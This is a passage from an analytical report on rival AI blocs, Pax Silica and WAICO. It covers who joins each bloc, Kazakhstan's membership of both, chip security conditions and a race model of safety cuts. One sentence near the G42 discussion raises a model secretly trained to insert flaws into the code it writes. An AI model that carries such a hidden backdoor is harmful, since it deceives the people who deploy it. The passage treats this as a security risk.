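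The chip supply chain is a bigger source of bargaining power, but the countries the coalition needs there have good reasons to stay out. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that India, France and Japan could threaten to switch suppliers if the United States restricted access. That threat is credible for models, but none of the three has another source of enough advanced chips. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States in November. They could still join another group, but they have more to lose from a quarrel with the United States than Canada, which is already in a trade war with it. The MATCH Act, which would extend American controls to allied companies, offers an easy first test of whether Japan and South Korea would take a joint position with the Netherlands.

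## Do geography, trade, alliances or shared values predict who joins?

Defence treaties with the United States are the best predictor of which group a country has joined, and national income is almost as good. Trade with China and natural resources are much weaker predictors. But about 130 countries have joined neither group, and none of these factors explains very well whether a country joins either one.

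The table covers the 25 countries that have joined Pax Silica and the 36 known to have joined WAICO, excluding the United States and China. Kazakhstan is in both columns.

| | Pax Silica (25) | WAICO (36) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0 | 13 |
| Americas | 6 | 5 |
| Central Asia | 1 | 4 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | 9 | 4 |
| Middle East | 3 | 2 |
| Rest of Asia, and Australia | 6 | 8 |
| Defence treaty with the United States | 19 | 1 |
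| China is the largest trading partner | at least 9 | at least 16 |
| Democracy | 20 | 6 |
| Hybrid regime | 2 | 5 |
| Authoritarian regime | 3 | 23 |
| Voted at the UN in March 2022 against Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 22 | 13 |
| Important minerals or cheap energy | about 10 | about 20 |
| High income | 19 | 3 |

The treaty row includes NATO, the American treaties with Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, and the Rio Treaty of 1947, which covers much of Latin America. Regime types come from the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index for 2024, which doesn't rate Brunei or Dominica. Income levels come from the World Bank's 2025 classification. The trade figures are minimums because the data for some poorer countries are unreliable, and because Germany and India have each switched between China and the United States as their largest partner. The row on minerals and energy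 is a rough judgement.

WAICO's membership is slightly uncertain. China counts 38 founders, but only 37 are known by name. According to the Syrian news agency SANA, Pakistan's foreign minister told his country's senate that about 50 states had joined. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) names Egypt and Qatar among the 29 original signatories. This is probably a mistake, because neither is in the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, and that list matches Reuters' count of ten African and twelve Asian signatories.

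A crude way to compare the factors is to use each one to guess which group a country joined. Excluding Kazakhstan, 24 countries have joined only Pax Silica and 35 only WAICO. Guessing WAICO every time would be right for 35 of the 59 countries, or 59 percent, so a useful factor has to beat that. Guessing that treaty allies joined Pax Silica and everyone else joined WAICO is right for 53. Guesses based on income are right for 51, and those based on the UN vote for 44. Guesses based on democracy ratings are right for 47 of the 57 countries that have one. Guesses based on region are right for 42, even when the guess for each region is the group that more of its countries actually joined.

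### Neighbours on opposite sides

Distance affects AI mainly through delay. Sending a question to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and getting an answer back involves at least 10 milliseconds of travel time. That delay matters for some services but hardly at all for training, so companies can train models wherever they find enough electricity.

Neighbours can have a reason to do business without joining the same group. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, has become one of Asia's busiest places to build data centres, largely because Singapore is short of land and power. Yet Singapore signed with the United States and Malaysia with China. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that ASEAN has no common position on either Pax Silica or WAICO.

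Other neighbours have split in the same way: India and Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Oman, Costa Rica and Nicaragua, Argentina and Brazil. Proximity can push countries apart, because their worst disputes are often with their neighbours. India has fought wars with both China and Pakistan, so it isn't surprising that it chose the group without them. But disputes don't always keep countries out of the same group. Vietnam has a long-running territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea, as the Philippines does, but it still joined WAICO.

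Africa is the only region where geography seems to predict perfectly which bloc a country joins, with 13 members of WAICO and none of Pax Silica. This is probably because African countries are mostly poor, few have defence treaties with the United States, and China has been financing their networks for years. Location itself is probably not the reason, since Zambia's copper would be as useful to Pax Silica as Chile's.

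### Why trade with China doesn't decide it

Economists predict trade with a gravity equation, so called because it resembles Newton's law:

trade between two countries = G × (size of economy 1 × size of economy 2) ÷ distance^θ

G is a constant and θ measures how quickly trade falls with distance. *The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Disdier and Head, 2008) collected 1,467 estimates of θ and found an average of about 0.9. At that value, doubling the distance cuts trade by 46 percent. Shipping costs explain part of this. Buyers also know nearby suppliers better, and nearby countries are more likely to share a language or a trade agreement.

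The Philippines shows how strongly this favours China in Asia. The American economy is about one and a half times the size of China's, but Washington is almost five times as far from Manila as Beijing is. The equation therefore predicts that the Philippines will trade almost three times as much with China as with the United States. It actually trades about twice as much with China, but it still signed with the United States.

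So did Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all of which trade more with China than with any other country. Trade looks somewhat more useful as a predictor if we compare only China and the United States, since most of WAICO's members trade more with China. But the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found in 2025 that about 70 percent of all economies do too.

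Trade with China can push a country towards a US-led bloc or away from one. Exporters who depend on Chinese customers will lobby their government not to offend Beijing. But a government that depends on China may want protection, especially if China has used trade against it before. China restricted Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. South Korean companies lost business in China in 2017 over an American missile-defence system, and Japan had trouble getting Chinese rare earths in 2010 during a dispute over islands. All three countries later became founding members of Pax Silica.

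Where supply chains have moved after leaving China doesn't predict membership either. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) cites research showing that American companies have shifted purchases and investment towards Vietnam, Mexico and India. Economists call such countries connectors because they trade with both sides and gain when the two sides trade less with each other. India joined Pax Silica, Vietnam joined WAICO, and Mexico joined neither.

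### Investment and votes at the United Nations

There is good evidence that political alignment increasingly affects trade and investment, though trade may not determine alignment. Most economists who study this measure how close two governments are by comparing their votes in the UN General Assembly.

The simplest measure of political alignment between two countries is the share of UN General Assembly resolutions on which they vote the same way. But that share can fall just because the Assembly votes on more divisive subjects. To address this, *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) estimates each country's position on a single line, called its ideal point. For each resolution, the model also estimates where on the line support gives way to opposition, and how sharply. The Assembly votes on some resolutions with almost the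 same wording year after year, which makes it possible to compare positions over time. The gap between two countries' ideal points is the political distance between them.

In the International Monetary Fund's *Changing Global Linkages* (2024), Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues sorted countries into US-leaning, China-leaning and non-aligned groups. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between the US-leaning and China-leaning groups fell by about 12 percent, and foreign investment by about 20 percent, relative to flows within each group. The IMF had found in 2023 that investment was more concentrated among politically close countries than among neighbouring ones. According to a study cited by Toledo and Montes-Rojas, political alignment became roughly twice as important for investment between 2016 and 2022.

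Toledo and Montes-Rojas built this effect into a model of an economy that imports AI capital, such as chips and data centres. Investors who hold an amount b of foreign assets pay a cost of κb²/2, where κ depends on the political distance G between the two countries:

κ(G) = κ̄ × (1 + γG)

Here G is political distance, which runs from 0 for fully aligned countries to 1, κ̄ is the cost that exists even at distance 0, and γ is how strongly distance raises the cost. In a simplified version, an investor who holds b units abroad and earns an extra return r on each has a total gain of rb − κb²/2, which is largest when b = r/κ. With the invented values r = 6, κ̄ = 1 and γ = 2, the investor puts 6 units into a fully aligned country, 3 into one at distance 0.5, and 2 into one at distance 1.

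In the full model, the losses grow faster than political distance, and they are larger for countries that are behind in AI, because those countries need foreign capital to catch up. This gives poorer countries a reason to avoid picking a side. But the model assumes that political distance discourages investment, so its results can't be evidence for that claim.

UN votes are less useful for predicting membership. In March 2022, 22 of the 25 Pax Silica partners voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, compared with 13 of the 36 WAICO partners (or 14, if the Congo that signed is the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The other three Pax Silica partners, India, Kazakhstan and El Salvador, abstained. Most of the exceptions are in WAICO, where Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya and others voted to deplore the invasion but joined a body that China leads and Russia helped to found.

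A measure based on many votes would have different problems. The Assembly votes often on Palestine, disarmament and colonial history, and Gulf states and India disagree with the United States on many of these resolutions, so the measure would make them look like unlikely partners for an American technology group. Alignment at the UN can also change quickly. In February 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on Ukraine that most of its European allies supported.

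### Alliances

Sharing sensitive technology takes trust, which alliances help provide. Allied governments usually have agreements on protecting each other's secrets, and their officials and armed forces already work together. An ally that let restricted chips reach China would also risk losing US protection, which gives Washington leverage it doesn't have over a non-ally such as Laos.

Of the 25 Pax Silica partners, 19 have a defence treaty with the United States. The exceptions are India, Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. On the WAICO side, only Brazil clearly has such a treaty, though Venezuela's status under the Rio Treaty is disputed.

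The Rio Treaty is a weak alliance, and six of the 19 count as allies only because of it. Without it, the number of allies falls to 13 for Pax Silica and zero for WAICO, which gives 48 correct guesses out of 59. The definition of an ally could instead be widened to include the Gulf monarchies. Qatar hosts the largest American base in the Middle East and is officially a "major non-NATO ally". But Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan have the same status, and all three joined WAICO.

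Alliances also don't explain whether a country joins a bloc at all. Of the 31 NATO members other than the United States, 22, including Canada, France, Poland and Turkey, haven't signed the Pax Silica declaration themselves, though the EU's signature covers some of them indirectly. None of the 31 has joined WAICO. An American alliance seems to keep a country out of the Chinese group much more reliably than it brings one into the American group.

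The order in which countries joined complicates the answer further. Of the 16 countries that signed from March 2026 onwards (counting the Netherlands, which signed in June), all but Kazakhstan have a defence treaty with the United States. Of the nine partners that signed before then and later joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration, only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea have one. The United States built its inner group around countries that had something it wanted, then added allies, some of which contribute little to the supply chain.

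### Shared values

Similar laws can make cooperation on AI easier. A hospital that wants to train a model on patients' records needs to know what a foreign court or police force could do with those records. The EU, for example, lets companies send personal data to Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and Argentina without special safeguards, because it considers their privacy laws good enough. All five belong to Pax Silica. Governments also worry about how a partner will use the technology, for instance to watch dissidents.

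In the table, democracies make up 20 of the 25 Pax Silica partners but only six of the 34 WAICO partners with a rating. This seems to strongly support shared values as an explanation, but most of Pax Silica's democracies are also American allies, so we need to separate shared values from alliances.

Among democracies that have a defence treaty with the United States, 17 joined the American group, Pax Silica, and one, Brazil, joined the Chinese group, WAICO. Among democracies without a treaty, three joined Pax Silica (India, Israel and Singapore) and five joined WAICO (Indonesia, Lesotho, Malaysia, Serbia and South Africa). El Salvador and Paraguay, which have a treaty but which the index rates as hybrid regimes, both joined Pax Silica. The numbers are small, but alliances seem to matter more than democracy.

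Democracy still seems to matter somewhat. Of the 29 countries with neither a treaty nor a democratic government, only Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica alone. These two are the hardest members to explain if the group is based on shared values. Both are ruled by unelected monarchs, and both signed within five weeks of the launch, before Sweden or Germany. They offered money and energy and accepted American security conditions. "Trusted" here seems to mean that Washington expects a country to protect the technology, regardless of how it treats its own citizens.

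WAICO's members don't share a type of government either. Brazil and South Africa, for example, hold competitive elections. The members are closer to sharing a dislike of being told what to do. At the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interprets as a rebuke to American policy. A democracy that can't buy enough chips could agree with Xi's warning as easily as a dictatorship could.

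### Minerals, energy and factories

Both groups include countries with important minerals. Pax Silica includes Chile (copper), Australia (lithium) and the Philippines (nickel), while WAICO includes Indonesia (nickel), Zambia (copper) and Myanmar (rare earths). Mining countries want customers and investment, and they can usually get these without joining a group.

Cheap energy matters less to most data centre owners than getting power soon. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so electricity that costs five cents less per kilowatt-hour saves its owner about 440 million dollars a year. But building such a site and filling it with chips can cost tens of billions of dollars. The Gulf states can offer cheap power soon, along with capital. Ethiopia and Laos have plenty of hydropower but can't offer that combination.

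Advanced manufacturing separates the groups much better than raw materials do. Daily Sabah's article argues that Pax Silica gathers the countries that control chokepoints in the supply chain, while WAICO gathers those that supply inputs or provide places to use the technology. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea do control chokepoints, and no WAICO partner has anything comparable. But most of Pax Silica's newer members, such as Greece and El Salvador, don't control one.

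Income may explain some of this pattern. Rich countries are more likely to combine advanced factories, American alliances and democratic governments. They also have less need of the training places and development help that China offers. With only 59 countries to compare, nobody can say with much confidence how much of the pattern each factor explains.

### Who got an invitation?

Washington decides whom to invite into Pax Silica, so membership isn't only each country's own choice, as these comparisons assume. Durante, the Singapore researcher, gave Fortune a different reason for almost every founding member. Japan and South Korea make advanced chips, Australia has minerals, Britain contributes to technical standards and works closely with American intelligence, and Israel brings expertise in AI and defence. With so many possible reasons, it's hard to predict who will join next, even though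 any country's membership is easy to explain afterwards. India wasn't invited to the launch, which caused complaints at home, but it signed ten weeks later with the same chip industry and form of government.

China is much less selective. In November its foreign ministry said it would welcome more countries, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Its ambassador in Washington called on the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Singapore was still considering its invitation when MDDI answered parliament. So a country outside WAICO has probably chosen not to join or is still deciding, while a country outside Pax Silica may never have been invited. The United States did not invite Bangladesh, for example, until August 2026.

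Signatures are also weak evidence of what a government would do if membership came to have serious disadvantages, because a country may sign a non-binding declaration only because it has no reason to refuse. The decisions are not independent of one another either. Germany and Greece signed on the same day as the EU, and the six Latin American signatories had governments friendly to President Trump. If Brazil's close election in October had gone the other way, the most important exception to the treaty rule might well have disappeared.

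### What would matter in a deeper bloc?

Members of a deeper bloc might share compute or a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters). Sharing compute would require a different kind of partner than sharing weights.

When a country shares compute, the chips stay in the data centre. The owner can see who is using them, limit how much each customer uses and cut off any customer that breaks the rules. This makes the risk fairly easy to manage, so a partner's power supply, money and willingness to accept inspections would probably matter more than its alliances or form of government. The United Arab Emirates already meets these conditions.

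Weights are much riskier because they are just a large file. Once someone has copied it, nobody can take it back. Suppose each member of a group has a 1 percent chance per year of losing the file to a spy or a careless employee, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of n members loses it is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 2 percent for two members, almost 10 percent for ten, and 23 percent for all 26 signatories of Pax Silica. A thief needs only one copy, so each new member adds risk for all the others, and the least careful member adds the most.

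Security ties would therefore matter most for sharing weights, though a defence treaty alone wouldn't be enough. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend dozens of countries but has shared weapon designs extensively only with Britain, under a 1958 agreement. Despite that relationship, Britain got no exception when Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that involved only using the models, not holding the weights. A group that shared the weights of the best American models would probably have only a few members and exclude most of Pax Silica.

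## Can a country belong to two blocs at once?

Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, and by late November 2026 it had not visibly lost anything as a result. It is the only country known to have joined both, but many others are hedging by keeping ties with both sides to avoid depending on either. American officials say countries will have to choose. But so far, the security conditions attached to American chips have mostly concerned what happens in a data centre, and a government can meet those without leaving WAICO.

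### Kazakhstan's two signatures

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's AI minister, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The next day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that officials settle seating and speaking order in advance, so Beijing doesn't seem to have minded the earlier signature.

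Kazakhstan's strongest offer to the United States is in energy and minerals. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) reports that the country mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators. Kazakhstan also processes beryllium, tantalum and niobium. The company behind a planned gallium plant expects its output of 15 tonnes a year to make Kazakhstan the world's second-largest producer, since very little gallium is made outside China.

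In return, Kazakhstan wants chips and investment. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first was late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. In June 2026 Kazakhstan signed agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. Madiyev says the site will cost 10 billion dollars and have 100,000 AI chips, as many as the EU originally planned for each of its gigafactories. He plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. Pax Silica itself has brought a much smaller benefit, a training programme with Stanford University for engineers and entrepreneurs from member countries, described in Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*.

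Kazakhstan mostly wants influence from WAICO. Madiyev told The Astana Times that countries now compete to shape international AI rules, and Kazakhstan has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. Kazakhstan's direct ties with China bring more money. Business Standard reports that local officials put Chinese investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion, though that covers every industry.

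### Did Washington send the letter?

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Jerusalem Post, that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, the broader document on AI cooperation that Kazakhstan had also signed. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote. They called signing the Pax Silica declaration a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An unnamed American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". The draft didn't mention China.

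There is no public evidence that the department sent this letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not learn when it would be sent, and the department refused to comment on a leaked document. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reported that the letter had not been sent and might still change. Some later accounts report that Washington warned its partners, but these seem to refer to the leak.

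The Pax Silica declaration doesn't forbid members from joining another group, so the letter would also have added a condition. Since only Kazakhstan had joined both groups, the main purpose was probably to discourage other countries from doing the same.

If so, the leak had little effect in Central Asia. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that four days later the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI research platform together. The two countries are also developing AI models for managing water. In Uzbekistan, which has joined only WAICO, the presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev said that American companies had the most advanced chips and models but Chinese open models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both".

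China used the leak to present itself as the less demanding partner. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said countries had the right to choose their own partners and AI models. But China was also recruiting that same week, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked Indonesia to help make WAICO a success, according to Sajid (2026) in *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry*.

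In October the State Department took a similar position in public, telling Business Standard that a Pax Silica member loses its claim to be trusted if it is also "substantively engaging" in projects built around a rival vision of AI. The draft was about membership, which anyone can check. Under the department's wording, a country that joins WAICO but does nothing in it could still be trusted, while one that stays out but works closely with China could not. The department hasn't explained what counts as substantive engagement.

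It also hasn't publicly acted on the statement. On 2 October Firebird signed an initial agreement with Kazakhtelecom, Kazakhstan's national telecoms company, to build a data centre. Kazakhstan didn't sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did 15 other members of Pax Silica, so its absence doesn't look like a punishment.

### Indonesia, Singapore and Saudi Arabia

Indonesia joined WAICO as a founder and wants to work with both China and the United States. Its economy minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said WAICO doesn't conflict with Pax Silica because WAICO is about using AI and Pax Silica is about the wider industry. Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica, although the Jakarta Post article that quotes him, *Indonesia walks AI tightrope between China, US* (2026), states that it had. The same newspaper's *ASEAN must navigate US-China AI rivalry* (2026) names only Singapore and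 the Philippines as Southeast Asian signatories. Indonesia's tie to the United States is a separate trade agreement. Analysts interviewed by Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, warned that joining WAICO could still limit Indonesia's access to American models.

Singapore is in Pax Silica and has an invitation to join WAICO. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament on 9 September that the government would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China, and that one-to-one comparisons between initiatives were not very meaningful. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* also cites a report that Chinese officials had offered Southeast Asian countries "exclusive privileges" for backing WAICO. If China did promise such privileges, it hasn't made them public. Singapore signed the San Francisco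 Declaration in November without announcing a decision on WAICO. Delay suits Singapore because an open invitation gives it some influence with both the US and China, and a refusal would annoy China.

Saudi Arabia isn't a known member of either group, but its state-owned company Humain has combined American and Chinese technology more than most countries that have signed agreements. The American security conditions on Humain's Nvidia chips evidently didn't prevent the company from building a platform on a Chinese open-weight model.

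### Choosing layer by layer

All three governments are treating AI as a collection of separate products. A country can buy chips from the United States, download models from China and write its rules with anyone it likes. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* argues that a country can also join both Pax Silica and WAICO without formally contradicting itself, because Pax Silica deals with physical supplies and WAICO with standards and training.

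That division isn't exact, since the Pax Silica declaration also covers frontier models and cooperation in enforcing controls on sensitive technology. But the two organisations require so little of their members that a country in both would be unlikely to have conflicting obligations.

In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), the economist Alicia García-Herrero argues that the world's AI hardware could divide into two systems, but that capabilities will keep spreading between them. She compares AI with telephone networks and the internet. Governments have put up barriers on the surface of these networks, such as China's Great Firewall, but the underlying systems stayed connected because a network is worth more when it reaches more people. AI hardware lacks this protection, and it is easy to restrict because a few suppliers control it and officials can count chips and stop shipments.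 Capabilities are harder to contain because published models can't be recalled and distillation is hard to detect.

This mostly fits what has happened so far. But smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips into China, so the restrictions on hardware are only partly effective. Access to software is also easier to restrict than García-Herrero suggests, because developers don't have to publish their next model. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

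Washington could also keep Chinese models off American chips without having to police every developer in the world, by writing a ban into the licences of the few hundred largest data centres. Enforcing the ban would take inspections, but the operators would have a lot to lose by cheating.

### Can trust be divided?

The American case against belonging to both blocs is that each would be dealing with the same government. Madiyev, for example, negotiates for American chips and also signed for Kazakhstan in Shanghai. If Pax Silica's working groups compare the weak points in their supply chains, every participant will learn things useful to China, and nobody can inspect what a ministry passes on. China could also pressure a country that relies on Chinese loans or customers, even if that country means to keep its promises. In the San Francisco Declaration, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure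 Foundations* (2026), the ten signatories tied the security of each to "the vigilance of all".

The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks Pax Silica is a good idea but questions using it to force countries to choose one bloc. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances* (2026), he says many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States and may not want to rely on Trump policies that might not last. The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June gave them a concrete reason to worry about that dependence.

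The security requirements on data centres offer a practical test of both positions, because they are where American officials have had to decide what they need a partner to do. They have imposed three main kinds of condition:

- Equipment: the Emirati company G42 had to remove Chinese hardware from its systems.
- Customers: under the November rule on remote access, operators need permission to sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
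- Custody: buyers must prevent chips from being diverted to anyone else.

A WAICO member can meet all three. Bloc membership doesn't explain which countries face extra licensing under the November rule either. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil belong to WAICO, Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, and Thailand isn't known to belong to either. Washington seems to have chosen these countries because chips and Chinese customers were going there.

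But the G42 case shows that a buyer can't combine layers freely. Chinese networking equipment in a building full of Nvidia chips could give a Chinese company access to the systems there, so the buyer may have to choose one side's hardware for the whole building. A downloaded Chinese model is a smaller risk. It can't send data back to its developer by itself if it runs on a closed network, though somebody could have trained it to put flaws in the code it writes.

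A supplier can therefore trust a partner that also belongs to another bloc, as long as it can check what the partner does, and chips in a data centre are relatively easy to check. Washington's argument is much stronger for things it can't check or take back, such as the weights of a frontier model or a list of vulnerabilities in another member's ports. Pax Silica hasn't shared model weights, and there is no public sign that it has shared lists of vulnerabilities. If it starts sharing either, members will have better reasons to object to Kazakhstan belonging to both groups.

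### What connector countries gain

Economists have studied hedging mainly through trade and investment. Connector countries can trade with both sides and attract investors who no longer want to invest in the rival bloc. Toledo and Montes-Rojas cite research showing that investment in non-aligned countries held steady or grew after 2022, while investment between the blocs fell.

Their own model has three blocs: A is aligned with the United States and advanced in AI, B is aligned with China and behind in AI, and C is the connector. The cost of investing abroad is again κ(G) = κ̄(1 + γG), where G is political distance. C counts as a connector if it is closer to each bloc than they are to each other:

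G(A,C) < G(A,B) and G(B,C) < G(A,B)

Its advantage is the cost of investing directly between the blocs minus the average cost of investing between C and each bloc. This simplifies to:

κ̄γ × [G(A,B) − ½(G(A,C) + G(B,C))]

The paper's example uses Mexico as the connector and places it at a distance of 0.15 from bloc A and 0.20 from bloc B, with the blocs 0.45 apart. Mexico's average distance from the two blocs is 0.175, so the bracket is 0.45 − 0.175 = 0.275.

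They measure the results as a change in lifetime consumption. A loss of 1 percent means that people would give up 1 percent of everything they will ever consume to avoid the split. These are the figures for a world where AI can readily replace workers:

| Distance between the blocs | A: US-aligned | B: China-aligned | C: connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (moderate) | −0.21% | −1.35% | +0.51% |
| 0.5 (intermediate) | −0.57% | −2.92% | +0.72% |
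| 0.9 (extreme) | −1.86% | −6.48% | +0.08% |

Bloc B loses most, partly because its companies find it harder to borrow. Losses also differ within countries. In the advanced economy, the poorest fifth of households lose 1.25 percent in a moderate split and the richest fifth lose 0.50 percent, mostly because poorer households depend more on wages. The connector gains from a moderate split but loses almost all of that gain in an extreme one.

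The paper also proposes a "Fragmented-AI Trilemma", in which a country can't have all three of a central bank that sets interest rates purely for domestic reasons, AI investment that flows wherever it is most productive, and protection from geopolitical shocks. If a crisis drove investors out of Kazakhstan and its currency fell, Nvidia's chips would become more expensive in local money. The central bank could raise interest rates to support the currency, but that would hurt businesses at home. The government could restrict capital flows, but the country would then get less of the investment it needs for data centres. Joining both blocs doesn't remove this problem and may add a second source of shocks.

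The general idea is plausible, but the paper's formal proof is inconsistent. The paper first states that higher investment costs make output less stable, then assumes that removing those costs leaves the country most exposed.

The paper's figures also don't match its formula. With the published estimates (κ̄ = 0.0102 and γ = 0.0513), moving from a distance of 0.3 to 0.9 raises the cost of investing abroad by about 3 percent, but the paper reports that the cost nearly quadruples. The paper also reports that the connector's costs are about 40 percent lower than those between the blocs, but the formula gives 1.4 percent. The table is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gains and losses.

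Two of the assumptions also fit AI badly. The first is that China's whole bloc lags, which makes more sense for partners such as Zambia than for China itself, the world's second AI power. The second is that Mexico's distances can represent those of every connector, but Kazakhstan borders China and Russia and has no close equivalent of Mexico's ties to the American market.

The fall in the connector's gain is still worth taking seriously, because other research that the paper cites also finds that connectors do best at intermediate levels of division. But a wider gap between the blocs wouldn't cause that fall by itself. If Mexico stayed at 0.15 and 0.20 while the blocs moved 0.9 apart, the formula would give it a larger advantage than before. The gain disappears only if the blocs also move away from the connector, for example by demanding that it choose between them.

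### What would make hedging impossible?

The threat in the draft letter was exclusion from Pax Silica, which would do a member very little harm today. A threat to refuse chip licences would be far more serious. Kazakhstan will presumably need American permission for its 100,000 chips, as it did for its first supercomputer, and a seat in WAICO is hardly worth losing them. If the United States made leaving WAICO a condition of the licences, Kazakhstan would probably leave. But it could still use Chinese models and work with Chinese scientists, so the demand might change very little besides its membership.

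To end hedging itself, the United States or China would have to restrict the technology. The United States could ban Chinese models from data centres that use its chips, which would force Humain to give up either the chips or the models. China could stop publishing its best models and offer them only through its own cloud services. Foreign users would then have to send their data to a Chinese company, which would give American security officials a much stronger objection than they have to downloaded models. China could also reserve gallium and rare earths for countries that stay out of Pax Silica. A war over Taiwan might end hedging within weeks, because there would be too few advanced chips even for America's closest allies.

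None of these restrictions was in force in early December 2026. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but says Pax Silica has no equivalent of NATO's mutual-defence treaty. Madiyev needs the chips in 2027, so the licences for Ekibastuz should show whether Washington means what it said in October.

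## Would rival blocs cut back on safety to stay ahead?

Rivalry between AI blocs would probably make them less careful, but in models of such races, hostility between the blocs can matter more than the number of blocs. In 2025 and 2026, American politicians have regularly cited China as a reason not to slow down, but some leading American companies have slowed down anyway, at least briefly.

### How a race trades safety for speed

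Much of the later work on this question starts from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

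A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

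Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

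s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

(If µ is at least en, they take full precautions.)

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two blocs each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five blocs, each chooses one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A bloc's precautions only matter when it wins, which happens half the time with two blocs but a fifth of the time with five.

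The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for all three states of knowledge they consider, with µ = 1. The inputs are invented, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages.

| Whose capability each bloc knows | Enmity | Disaster with two blocs | Disaster with five blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
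| Nobody's | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

In every row of the table, outcomes are worse when there are more blocs or more enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is also dangerous for blocs to know where they stand relative to their rivals. A bloc that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead.

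The rule about numbers has an exception. If capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each bloc knows only its own capability, five blocs can be safer than two. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two blocs and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak blocs cut corners in this case, and it's unlikely that all five are weak.

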